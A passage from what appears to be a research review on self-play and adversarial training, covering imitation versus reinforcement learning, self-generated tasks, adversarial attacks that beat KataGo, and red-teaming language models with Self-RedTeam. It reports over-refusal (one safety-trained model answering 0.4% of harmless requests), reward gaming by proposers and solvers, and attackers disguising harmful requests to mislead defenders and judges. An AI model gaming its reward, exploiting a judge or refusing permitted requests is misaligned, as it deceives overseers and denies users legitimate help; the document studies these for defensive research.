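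Another experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it kept reinforcement learning and changed only the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, two fixed language models, the learner improved at first, then levelled off, and its benchmark gains were smaller than with self-play. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51% to 52%.

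Liu and colleagues think the win rate rose because the learner was exploiting the fixed opponent's habits, but it would also rise if the learner were really getting better. Gemini had not become too easy either, since *P*(1 − *P*) from the Elo calculation is 0.23 at a win rate of 62.5%, close to its maximum of 0.25. The early losses may have mattered more. When a learner loses every game, its baseline approaches −1, so *A* approaches zero and the learner has almost nothing to learn from. The benchmark scores are better evidence than the win rate that an adapting opponent helps, but they don't show why.

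### How well imitation can generalise

Several earlier comparisons had concluded that models memorise their examples under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model to reproduce recorded answers, but generalise under reinforcement learning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attributed this result largely to the examples used. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. They trained models on 3,981 correct moves from small puzzles with one box, always with the same instructions, which named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right".

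When new instructions required the numbers 1 to 4 instead of the words up, down, left and right, the success rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, dropped from 98% to zero. The researchers then kept the new instructions but made the puzzle accept only the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it did not follow the new instructions. In every training example, using the words given in the instructions had meant using up, down, left and right, so this is another case of co-occurring features.

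Lin and colleagues separated the two rules by giving the moves random names in each training example and stating their meanings in the instructions. They also tried training on written reasoning along with the moves. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
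| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning and moves, fixed names | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning and moves, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut without any search for failures, but someone had to know to vary them. It didn't help with harder puzzles, but written reasoning did. In an arithmetic card game, combining varied instructions with written reasoning also did better than reinforcement learning on nearly every test. The exception was a Llama model playing five-card hands, where reinforcement learning scored 37% and the combination scored 23%.

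The written reasoning came from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones. The recorded examples therefore stored the results of an earlier search by trial and error, much as the robust image dataset of Ilyas and colleagues stored the results of adversarial training. The reinforcement learning runs were also a fairly weak baseline in places, since the Llama model reached only 43% on familiar Sokoban puzzles. Neither task has an opponent, so the results concern reinforcement learning in general more than self-play.

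In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used imitation and self-play one after the other, which gives a rough idea of what each contributes. They had a language model write 26 new games to add to SPIRAL's three, while fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information. A second model from a different family then reprogrammed each game from its written rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions produced different outcomes. This check matters because a game's rules can serve as a source of answers only if the program implements them correctly.

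Qwen3-4B-Base initially averaged 45.5% on 13 benchmarks. Training it to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself raised this to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Imitation supplied 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, but self-play came second, when there was less left to gain. The 2.4-point gain from self-play required a new baseline that also uses results from related game variants. With SPIRAL's role baselines, self-play added only 0.2 points, because those baselines become unreliable when there are hundreds of variants and training revisits most of them only a few times.

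The choice of benchmarks explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and SPIRAL's. Imitation helped most with logic puzzles and with keeping track of changing situations, and SPIRAL had no benchmarks devoted to either. On mathematics alone, imitation training on SPIRAL's three games added about 7 points in Li and colleagues' tests and about 6 in SPIRAL's.

The content of the records mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the moves, imitation lowered the average to 28.8%, well below the untrained model. For the same number of records, increasing the variety from 4 to 23 families of games raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all the families included, using more than about 1,000 records made little difference. A model can therefore learn a lot from a fixed collection that is varied enough, which agrees with Lin and colleagues'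 findings.

Some methods called self-play still train a model to match a fixed dataset. In *SPACE*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), the previous version of a model answers prompts for which people have already supplied good answers, and the new version learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart. An older method, SPIN, trained on the difference between the scores of the human and generated answers. Once the answers are identical, that difference is zero whatever the model's weights are, so it can no longer guide training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SPIN's performance peaked in the second round and then declined. SPACE avoids this problem by scoring each kind of answer separately, and with 50,000 human answers it outperformed ordinary supervised training on 200,000. Even in the ideal case, though, the model's answers end up with the same distribution as the human ones, so training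 does not separate two features that always occur together in the human answers.

Self-play has a narrower advantage than the slogan about memorising and generalising suggests. It can make a learner better than its teachers, as in Go, and it can bring further improvement after imitation has produced most of its gains. Imitation can also generalise well if the examples are varied and contain good reasoning, though such examples often come from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Of these experiments with language models, only Lin and colleagues' tests with changed instructions, in Sokoban and the card game, examined whether training had removed a particular shortcut, which an average over benchmarks cannot show.

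### When a model writes its own tasks

A model that trains only by playing games gets only the tasks those games contain. Proposer-solver self-play is more flexible because the proposer can write any task the solver can attempt, but a bad task can corrupt the training data. *Survive or Collapse* examines this danger with Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver predicts the output. The proposer receives a higher reward when the solver fails more often.

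The researchers varied a filter on the training data and the rewards for the solver and the proposer. The strict filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, any response in a readable format got in. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on the share of its 16 attempts that agreed on an answer. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's failures, which were judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

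They repeated the experiment in a made-up language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one output, a whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy in both languages.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
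| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every run with the filter learned, and every run without it ended far below the untrained model. The collapse happened in two ways. One occurred when the reward was for agreement, and the solver learned to be consistent instead of correct. Suppose 12 of its 16 attempts answer 7 and the other 4 answer 9. Each 7 earns 0.75 and each 9 earns 0.25, so training favours 7 even if the right answer is 9. Once all 16 agree, they all earn the maximum, and nothing pushes the solver to change. Without the filter, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy came close to its maximum of 1 within about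 200 steps.

Solvers with a reward based on the true output failed because many programs had no single true output. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering inside Python, on how the computer displays decimal numbers, or on side effects. The solver could not reliably predict these outputs, and the proposer was rewarded when the solver failed, so the training data filled up with such programs until the solver's reward carried no useful information.

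The made-up language separates the two causes by ruling out ambiguous programs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded based on the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy in this language, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. *Survive or Collapse* concludes that filtering matters more than the reward and that no reward is enough without filtering. The second claim holds for Python but seems too broad for the made-up language, where the reward based on the true output prevented a collapse but produced little learning.

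With the filter off and a reward for agreement, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. The researchers suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge. But they also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, and it is not obvious how both claims can be right.

Still using the reward for agreement, they then let a fixed share of the failed programs through the filter. Admitting 5% of them widened the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output prediction test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% of the failed programs were admitted, but it was 0.4% when 40% were. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other coding tasks remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched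 only that average would have missed the collapse.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run whose filter stayed strict. Admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

### Why the learning levels off

Filtering prevents a collapse but does not sustain learning. In the best Python run, progress was rapid for about 160 steps, slowed as the solver went back over old tasks, and stopped after about 440. Late in a strictly filtered run with the reward for agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were entering the training data.

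Other systems level off sooner. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) followed two maths models that repeatedly trained on their own answers to problems. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, probably because errors in their answers accumulated.

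Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a loop stalls when it produces more data without giving the model anything new to learn. In one earlier system, for example, the proposer drifted towards programs that simply return their input. To estimate how much there is to learn from some data, they add up, over every word or word fragment *z*ᵢ,

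log[1/*P*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ)] − log[1/*P*ₘ(*z*ᵢ)]

where *P*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to *z*ᵢ just before training on it, and *P*ₘ is the probability it gives after training on everything. Trivial data has a low total because the model predicts it well from the start, and random data has a low total because the predictions never improve. In a small coding experiment, the total fluctuated widely from round to round instead of rising. The measure is new and little tested, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can learn patterns that are of no use for the task. One of their proposed remedies is to have the proposer look for outside material that matches what the solver currently finds difficult.

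In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the tasks useful by tying them to a fixed set of 3,323 theorems they wanted a model to prove. The solver writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so wrong proofs are caught. For each theorem still unproved, a proposer writes a related but simpler one, and the solver makes eight attempts at it. The proposer gets no reward if all eight fail or if the new theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, its reward is the solver's failure rate multiplied by a score from the Guide, another copy of the model. The Guide judges whether the new theorem is relevant to the target and cleanly stated. If six of the eight attempts fail and the Guide gives 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, before rescaling.

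When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began producing long statements with many alternatives joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its theorems, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The solver could prove more of the proposer's theorems than before, but proved fewer of the targets. Examples can therefore be correctly checked and suitably difficult and still teach little that helps with the target problems.

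From the training curves, the researchers estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, but the estimates varied by only 1.1 points when the researchers left out random parts of the data. The full method's estimate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Training with a proposer that never saw the targets and had no Guide did not improve on ordinary reinforcement learning.

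A proposer that saw the targets but did not learn helped at first, until the solver had mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, and it ended up behind both versions that kept learning. This is some of the most direct evidence that tasks should adapt to the solver. Adapting them depends, however, on the solver's attempts staying varied. Under one common training method the attempts became nearly identical, so the solver proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and it stopped improving.

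The Guide's criteria for a useful theorem came from the researchers, who read the theorems generated in a long trial run, noted their flaws and instructed the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. A fixed dataset can also supply some of this direction. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 queries under various conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. The most varied set written without examples scored 12.0. When the model could draw on all 175 tasks in a human-written collection, the score rose to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0.

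Yu and colleagues also found that most research on self-play with language models concerns tasks a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. For creative writing or open-ended conversation, the answer source is usually a judge model, which may pick an answer for its length, formatting or confident tone. On 150 examples chosen to expose these biases, nine judge models picked the better answer 36% to 54% of the time without written criteria and 64% to 84% of the time with them. A solver trained with a judge that lacks such criteria could earn much of its reward through style alone.

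## Go programs that remain beatable after adversarial training

### Why Go should favour the defender

Go is a useful test of adversarial training partly because the rules settle who has won, so no judge model is needed. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, which leaves far fewer ways to attack than typing any text or altering any pixel. One side's gain is the other's loss, so in principle a program could become impossible to exploit without playing worse against ordinary opponents, whereas robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy. The best programs are also much stronger than people. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat the program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수*.

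Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive.

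### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learned through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Its search before each move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022, using 4,096 visits per move, was already much better than any human.

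An adversary trained to beat KataGo started with random network weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. It played weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory, then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another adversary.

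The new adversary found a much deeper weakness. It builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the version with the passing fix at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the ordinary version at 10 million visits.

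Yet this adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors loops to fade among very strong players. Human experts also learned the adversary's trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several top programs. A person who understands the trick can easily defend against it by capturing the stones inside the ring.

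Whatever KataGo uses to judge a group's safety must be right in nearly all the positions that arise in self-play, or the program would not be so strong. But it misjudges rings, so they are examples that distinguish KataGo's test from a correct one.

### Practising hand-written positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more rings that fooled the program. Nobody had to label the positions, because KataGo learned from the results of the games. Even at 0.08%, these games would have supplied about a million training positions by May 2024, if they were of typical length.

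Adversarial training worked against the original adversary. FAR AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports on its website *Adversarial policies in Go* that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary without any search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network. One, descended from the original adversary, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a new arrangement of stones inside the ring. Another started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had discovered rings, and found a different weakness. KataGo would sacrifice two stones for no benefit, expecting to recapture one. A rule against repeating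 an earlier board position then forbade the recapture, so an enemy group that should have died survived. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. In the published version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) summarise the result by saying that the attack raised the win rate against this defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute. They give no search budget for the 92% in that summary,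 so the figures at 4,096 and 65,536 visits are more informative.

The larger ring was also easier for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, needed more than 20 attempts with the earlier ring to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger one, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. In the earlier win, he timed a threat to other stones to coincide with KataGo's last chance to save its ring. FAR AI suggests that the final threat works better if it looks like a natural move made for another purpose.

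### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that somebody has noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary, trained KataGo to beat the adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

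KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it faced, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games remained in its training data. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained a new adversary against the final defender alone. It started from the same early, ring-free stage as the gift adversary and never played the defenders from rounds one to eight. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. This ring included pairs of stones that are normally very hard to cut apart. The adversary threatened to separate one pair, and KataGo protected the connection when it should have captured some of the many enemy stones within reach.

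Training this adversary took 1,401 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), less than 5% of the 28,296 that went into the defender. However, most of the defender's total had gone into ordinary training before the nine rounds began. The original adversary and the rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days. Compared with that part of the defence alone, the new adversary took about 21% as much compute.

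The nine rounds of adversarial training also somewhat weakened the network's ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. In theory, a perfectly robust player need not be weaker.

### A different kind of network

Tseng and colleagues also asked whether the weakness came from KataGo's use of a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is alive, and that this procedure fails on some larger groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so it might evaluate ring-shaped groups better.

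The researchers trained a transformer by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. A version using 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals. An adversary then beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings of stones. The original adversary, which had never played this network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

This result rules out convolution as the only cause. The researchers did not adversarially train the transformer, however, so they did not test whether a transformer would learn more from such training. The attack, including the original adversary's training, took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer.

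Hybrid designs may help more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) proposes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier paper on this design found it more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, describes the 2026 networks as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. Stronger ordinary play is not evidence that they handle rings, and the results above extend only to May 2024. In August 2026 the Chinese professional Ke Jie said that deliberately foolish, messy play could still beat top Go programs, even when the program had a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's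 *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. The play he described resembles these attacks, but he did not specify a ring or a version of KataGo.

### What more search could fix

The table gives each adversary's percentage of wins by the number of visits the defender used per move. The adversaries always used 600.

| Defender | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
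| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New interior shape | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the early stage | 81% | 4% | – |
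| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the original | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | – | – | 78% |

The defences made some attacks much less effective against deep search. The undefended network still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits, about 2,400 times the number in the first row. After nine rounds of training, eight times as much search reduced the two new adversaries' win rates from 81% and 91% to 4% and 5%. Against the ninth-round adversary, however, 16 times as much search helped only modestly.

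It is hard to know whether longer training would have made the new adversaries succeed at high search budgets. Both had stopped improving, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The low win rates are evidence that the target is harder to beat, but they do not prove that no effective attack exists.

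Without any search, the gift adversary and the two new ones won between 13% and 29% of games against defenders using 512 visits, so the adversaries were not winning just because they searched more. Each defender needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. A program that correctly evaluated these strategies as weak should have needed a smaller increase against them.

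### Why practice did not teach the general rule

Searching for failures requires correct answers, which are easier to obtain in Go but not automatic. At one point, the gift adversary prolonged 59% of its training games to the move limit, where the program scored an unfinished board. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as heavy losses. A subtler problem arises in self-play from a hand-written position, where the result can reinforce KataGo's error if both copies misjudge an endangered ring as safe.

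These problems do not explain why KataGo beat the adversaries it trained against but lost to new ones. The rings vary in size, position and the shapes of the stones inside, but a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo seems to have learned the variants it practised and only part of what they had in common. During the first four defensive rounds, it also improved against an adversary it never met in training, which had been trained to beat the December 2023 network, but further rounds brought no more improvement.

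A small share of adversarial games could explain why the hand-written positions failed. This explanation is less convincing for the nine rounds, where 18% of games were against an adversary, although those rounds made up only about 2% of the final network's training steps. Raising the share for a short period was not enough, but training with many such games from the beginning might work better.

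Another plausible explanation is the way the network represents groups. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, Black was winning because White's ring was in danger, but the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Like a minimal edit to a movie review, the swap changes little except the feature of interest, so it is good evidence that the ring causes the error. It does not show which calculation inside the network goes wrong. At 2,048 visits the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%, so more search could correct the network's judgement.

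Self-play may leave that error in place because the program plays only against copies of itself, which share the error. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a flawed method for judging groups. The transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison both became vulnerable early in self-play, and more vulnerable as they grew stronger. This fits the explanation, but both networks used the same general training method, so the comparison cannot show whether the fault lies in self-play or in a wider limitation of deep learning.

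The nine rounds added opponents, but each new adversary continued from the previous one. The adversaries' rings varied in size and position, and some contained unusual local fights, but all were part of the same broad strategy, so KataGo faced few kinds of opponent despite seeing many examples.

According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two errors that more adversarial training could remove, or so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. Most of the reliable attacks used rings, which suggests a single underlying weakness. But the gift attack exploited something else, and nine rounds of adversarial training did not cover even all the variations on rings.

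### Training against a league

League training is meant to give self-play a wider range of opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. Its main agents trained to beat the whole league, including earlier versions of its members, and practised more often against opponents they struggled to beat. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, so they could use strategies that would lose to almost anyone else, as the Go adversaries do. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the league.

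Exploiters restarted periodically, which encouraged them to find new strategies instead of refining one. The league also kept frozen copies of its players, so a main agent continued to face old strategies that current players no longer used. These measures address the narrowness of self-play and the tendency to forget how to beat earlier opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method, MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and game environments together, since an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain environments.

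Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods using a population of strategies might discover attacks like the ring and train programs to resist them, but they did not test this in Go. Their nine rounds resemble a very small league, with one main agent and one exploiter that never restarts. A larger league could add the missing variety, but it would take considerable compute. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Training the original adversary from scratch took 2,223 GPU-days, so training nine that way would take about 20,000, almost as much as all the training of the 2022 KataGo network.

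Tseng and colleagues therefore also recommend developing more efficient ways to find attacks, and defenders that keep learning while an adversary probes them. Training against more opponents would help most if their variety taught the network a general way to judge rings of stones. If the network kept learning each shape separately, training would have to cover the important variants before an attacker found them.

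## Safety training of language models against generated attacks

In Go, the rules determine who wins, but safety training needs a person or another model to judge whether a language model's reply to an attack is harmful. The judge must also notice unnecessary refusals, because a model can avoid every harmful reply by refusing every request.

### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as both attackers and judges. Their program was meant to add a sentence to a story without letting any character get hurt. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed likely to describe an injury.

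The classifier was first trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then on examples from three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored low. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. In the third, contractors edited more snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the results. Contractors submitted only snippets they believed described an injury, but the labellers agreed on just 46% of the first round's training snippets.

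After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The researchers replaced an ordinary snippet with each adversarial one, so the classifier did not improve just because it had more data. The improvement did not show on an ordinary test set, where the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets.

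Contractors could still find failures, though these were often mild or ambiguous. Members of the research team, who searched differently, found cases with direct injuries, so the contractors' difficulty was partly due to how they searched. Snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that most of the remaining errors had been there from the start.

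### One model in both roles

Human attackers are slow, and the classifier they attacked was tiny by present standards. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) automate the search for attacks with Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender.

Each game starts from one of 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. In half of the games, the attacker rewrites the request, trying to make a harmful one look innocent while keeping its purpose, or a harmless one look suspicious. In the other games, the request goes to the defender unchanged. The attacker and defender can both reason privately before they write anything the other sees.

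A separate judge model, WildGuard-7B, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Let *h* be the reward for a harmless reply and *r* the reward for refusing or answering when appropriate. The defender's reward for each outcome is then:

| Request, according to the judge | Reply, according to the judge | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
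| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | *h* − *r* |
| Harmful | Harmful | −*h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | *h* + *r* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Harmful | −*h* + *r* |

The attacker receives the defender's reward with the opposite sign, so it also wins by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without harmless requests in the mix, the defender could win by always refusing, but refusing a harmless request gives it 2*r* less than answering. The attacker gets a further reward when the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the original.

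Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it answered on one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. In the same comparison, the model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 94.8%.

The table also shows that if *h* and *r* are equal, a harmful reply to a request the judge considers harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal. An attacker would therefore gain little by disguising a harmful request well enough to mislead the judge, even though the defender may most need practice on such requests.

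Attacks were more varied when the defender improved during training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 published categories. One category accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from an attacker trained against a frozen defender, while no category accounted for more than 29.8% of those from the self-play attacker. However, the same model plays both roles in self-play, so the attacker can also acquire the defender's tendency to refuse. The Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models.

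### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game. In this version, the judge gives an unsafe reply −1 and a safe reply between 0 and 1, and a refusal always gets at least 0. The attacker chooses prompts to lower the average score, and the defender chooses replies to raise it:

min over attackers, max over defenders: *E*[ score(prompt, reply) ]

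According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. Suppose instead that one prompt gets an unsafe reply. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching strategies, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

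The same steps show that every prompt still gets a safe reply at an approximate equilibrium, as long as neither side could gain 0.5 or more by switching strategies. This is hard to verify for the attacker because the condition covers every prompt that anyone could write. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but new adversaries still beat it.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the judge is correct, since it defines a "safe" reply as one the judge scores at 0 or more. If the judge scores some kind of harmful reply as safe, a defender that gives such replies can still be at equilibrium, so training may not correct it.

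The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually choose among several at random. Suppose the attacker sends a prompt that the defender can only refuse, for a score of 0. On a second prompt, the defender gives an unsafe reply, worth −1, half the time and an excellent one, worth 1, the other half. The average is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt. Both players are at equilibrium, even though the second prompt gets an unsafe reply half the time.

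Finally, the rewards used in training don't match the theorem's scores. Liu and colleagues handle this by treating the extra requirements as limits on how each side may play, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits. One limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the blanket refusal that the proof relies on. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests, but this assumes that a defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

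### Self-play against a fixed set of requests

For comparison, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train the same models as defenders on a fixed set of requests. They also tried adding 30,000 supervised examples, answered by the original model, to both methods to preserve ordinary conversation. In the results for Qwen2.5-14B below, the conversation score is the percentage of replies that a judge model preferred to a reference model's, corrected for length.

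| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Disguised harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Fixed requests and auxiliary data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play and auxiliary data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

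Self-play cut the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 51.4% to 27.2%, but the model became much worse at conversation. Adding the auxiliary data restored its conversation score but reduced the safety improvement over fixed requests from 24.2 percentage points to 13.3.

Self-play showed no gain on some tests. On DAN, a set of attacks collected from the internet, the rate of harmful replies with the auxiliary data was 10.6% after self-play and 10.4% after training on fixed requests. On XSTest, a test of appropriate refusal, the self-play model refused slightly fewer harmful requests and answered slightly fewer harmless ones.

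The advantage was also less consistent in other models. With auxiliary data, self-play did better than fixed requests on seven of nine measures of harmful replies or refusals for Qwen2.5-14B and on eight for the 3B version. It did better on only three for Qwen2.5-7B and two for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models still did better with self-play on WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied the starting requests for training.

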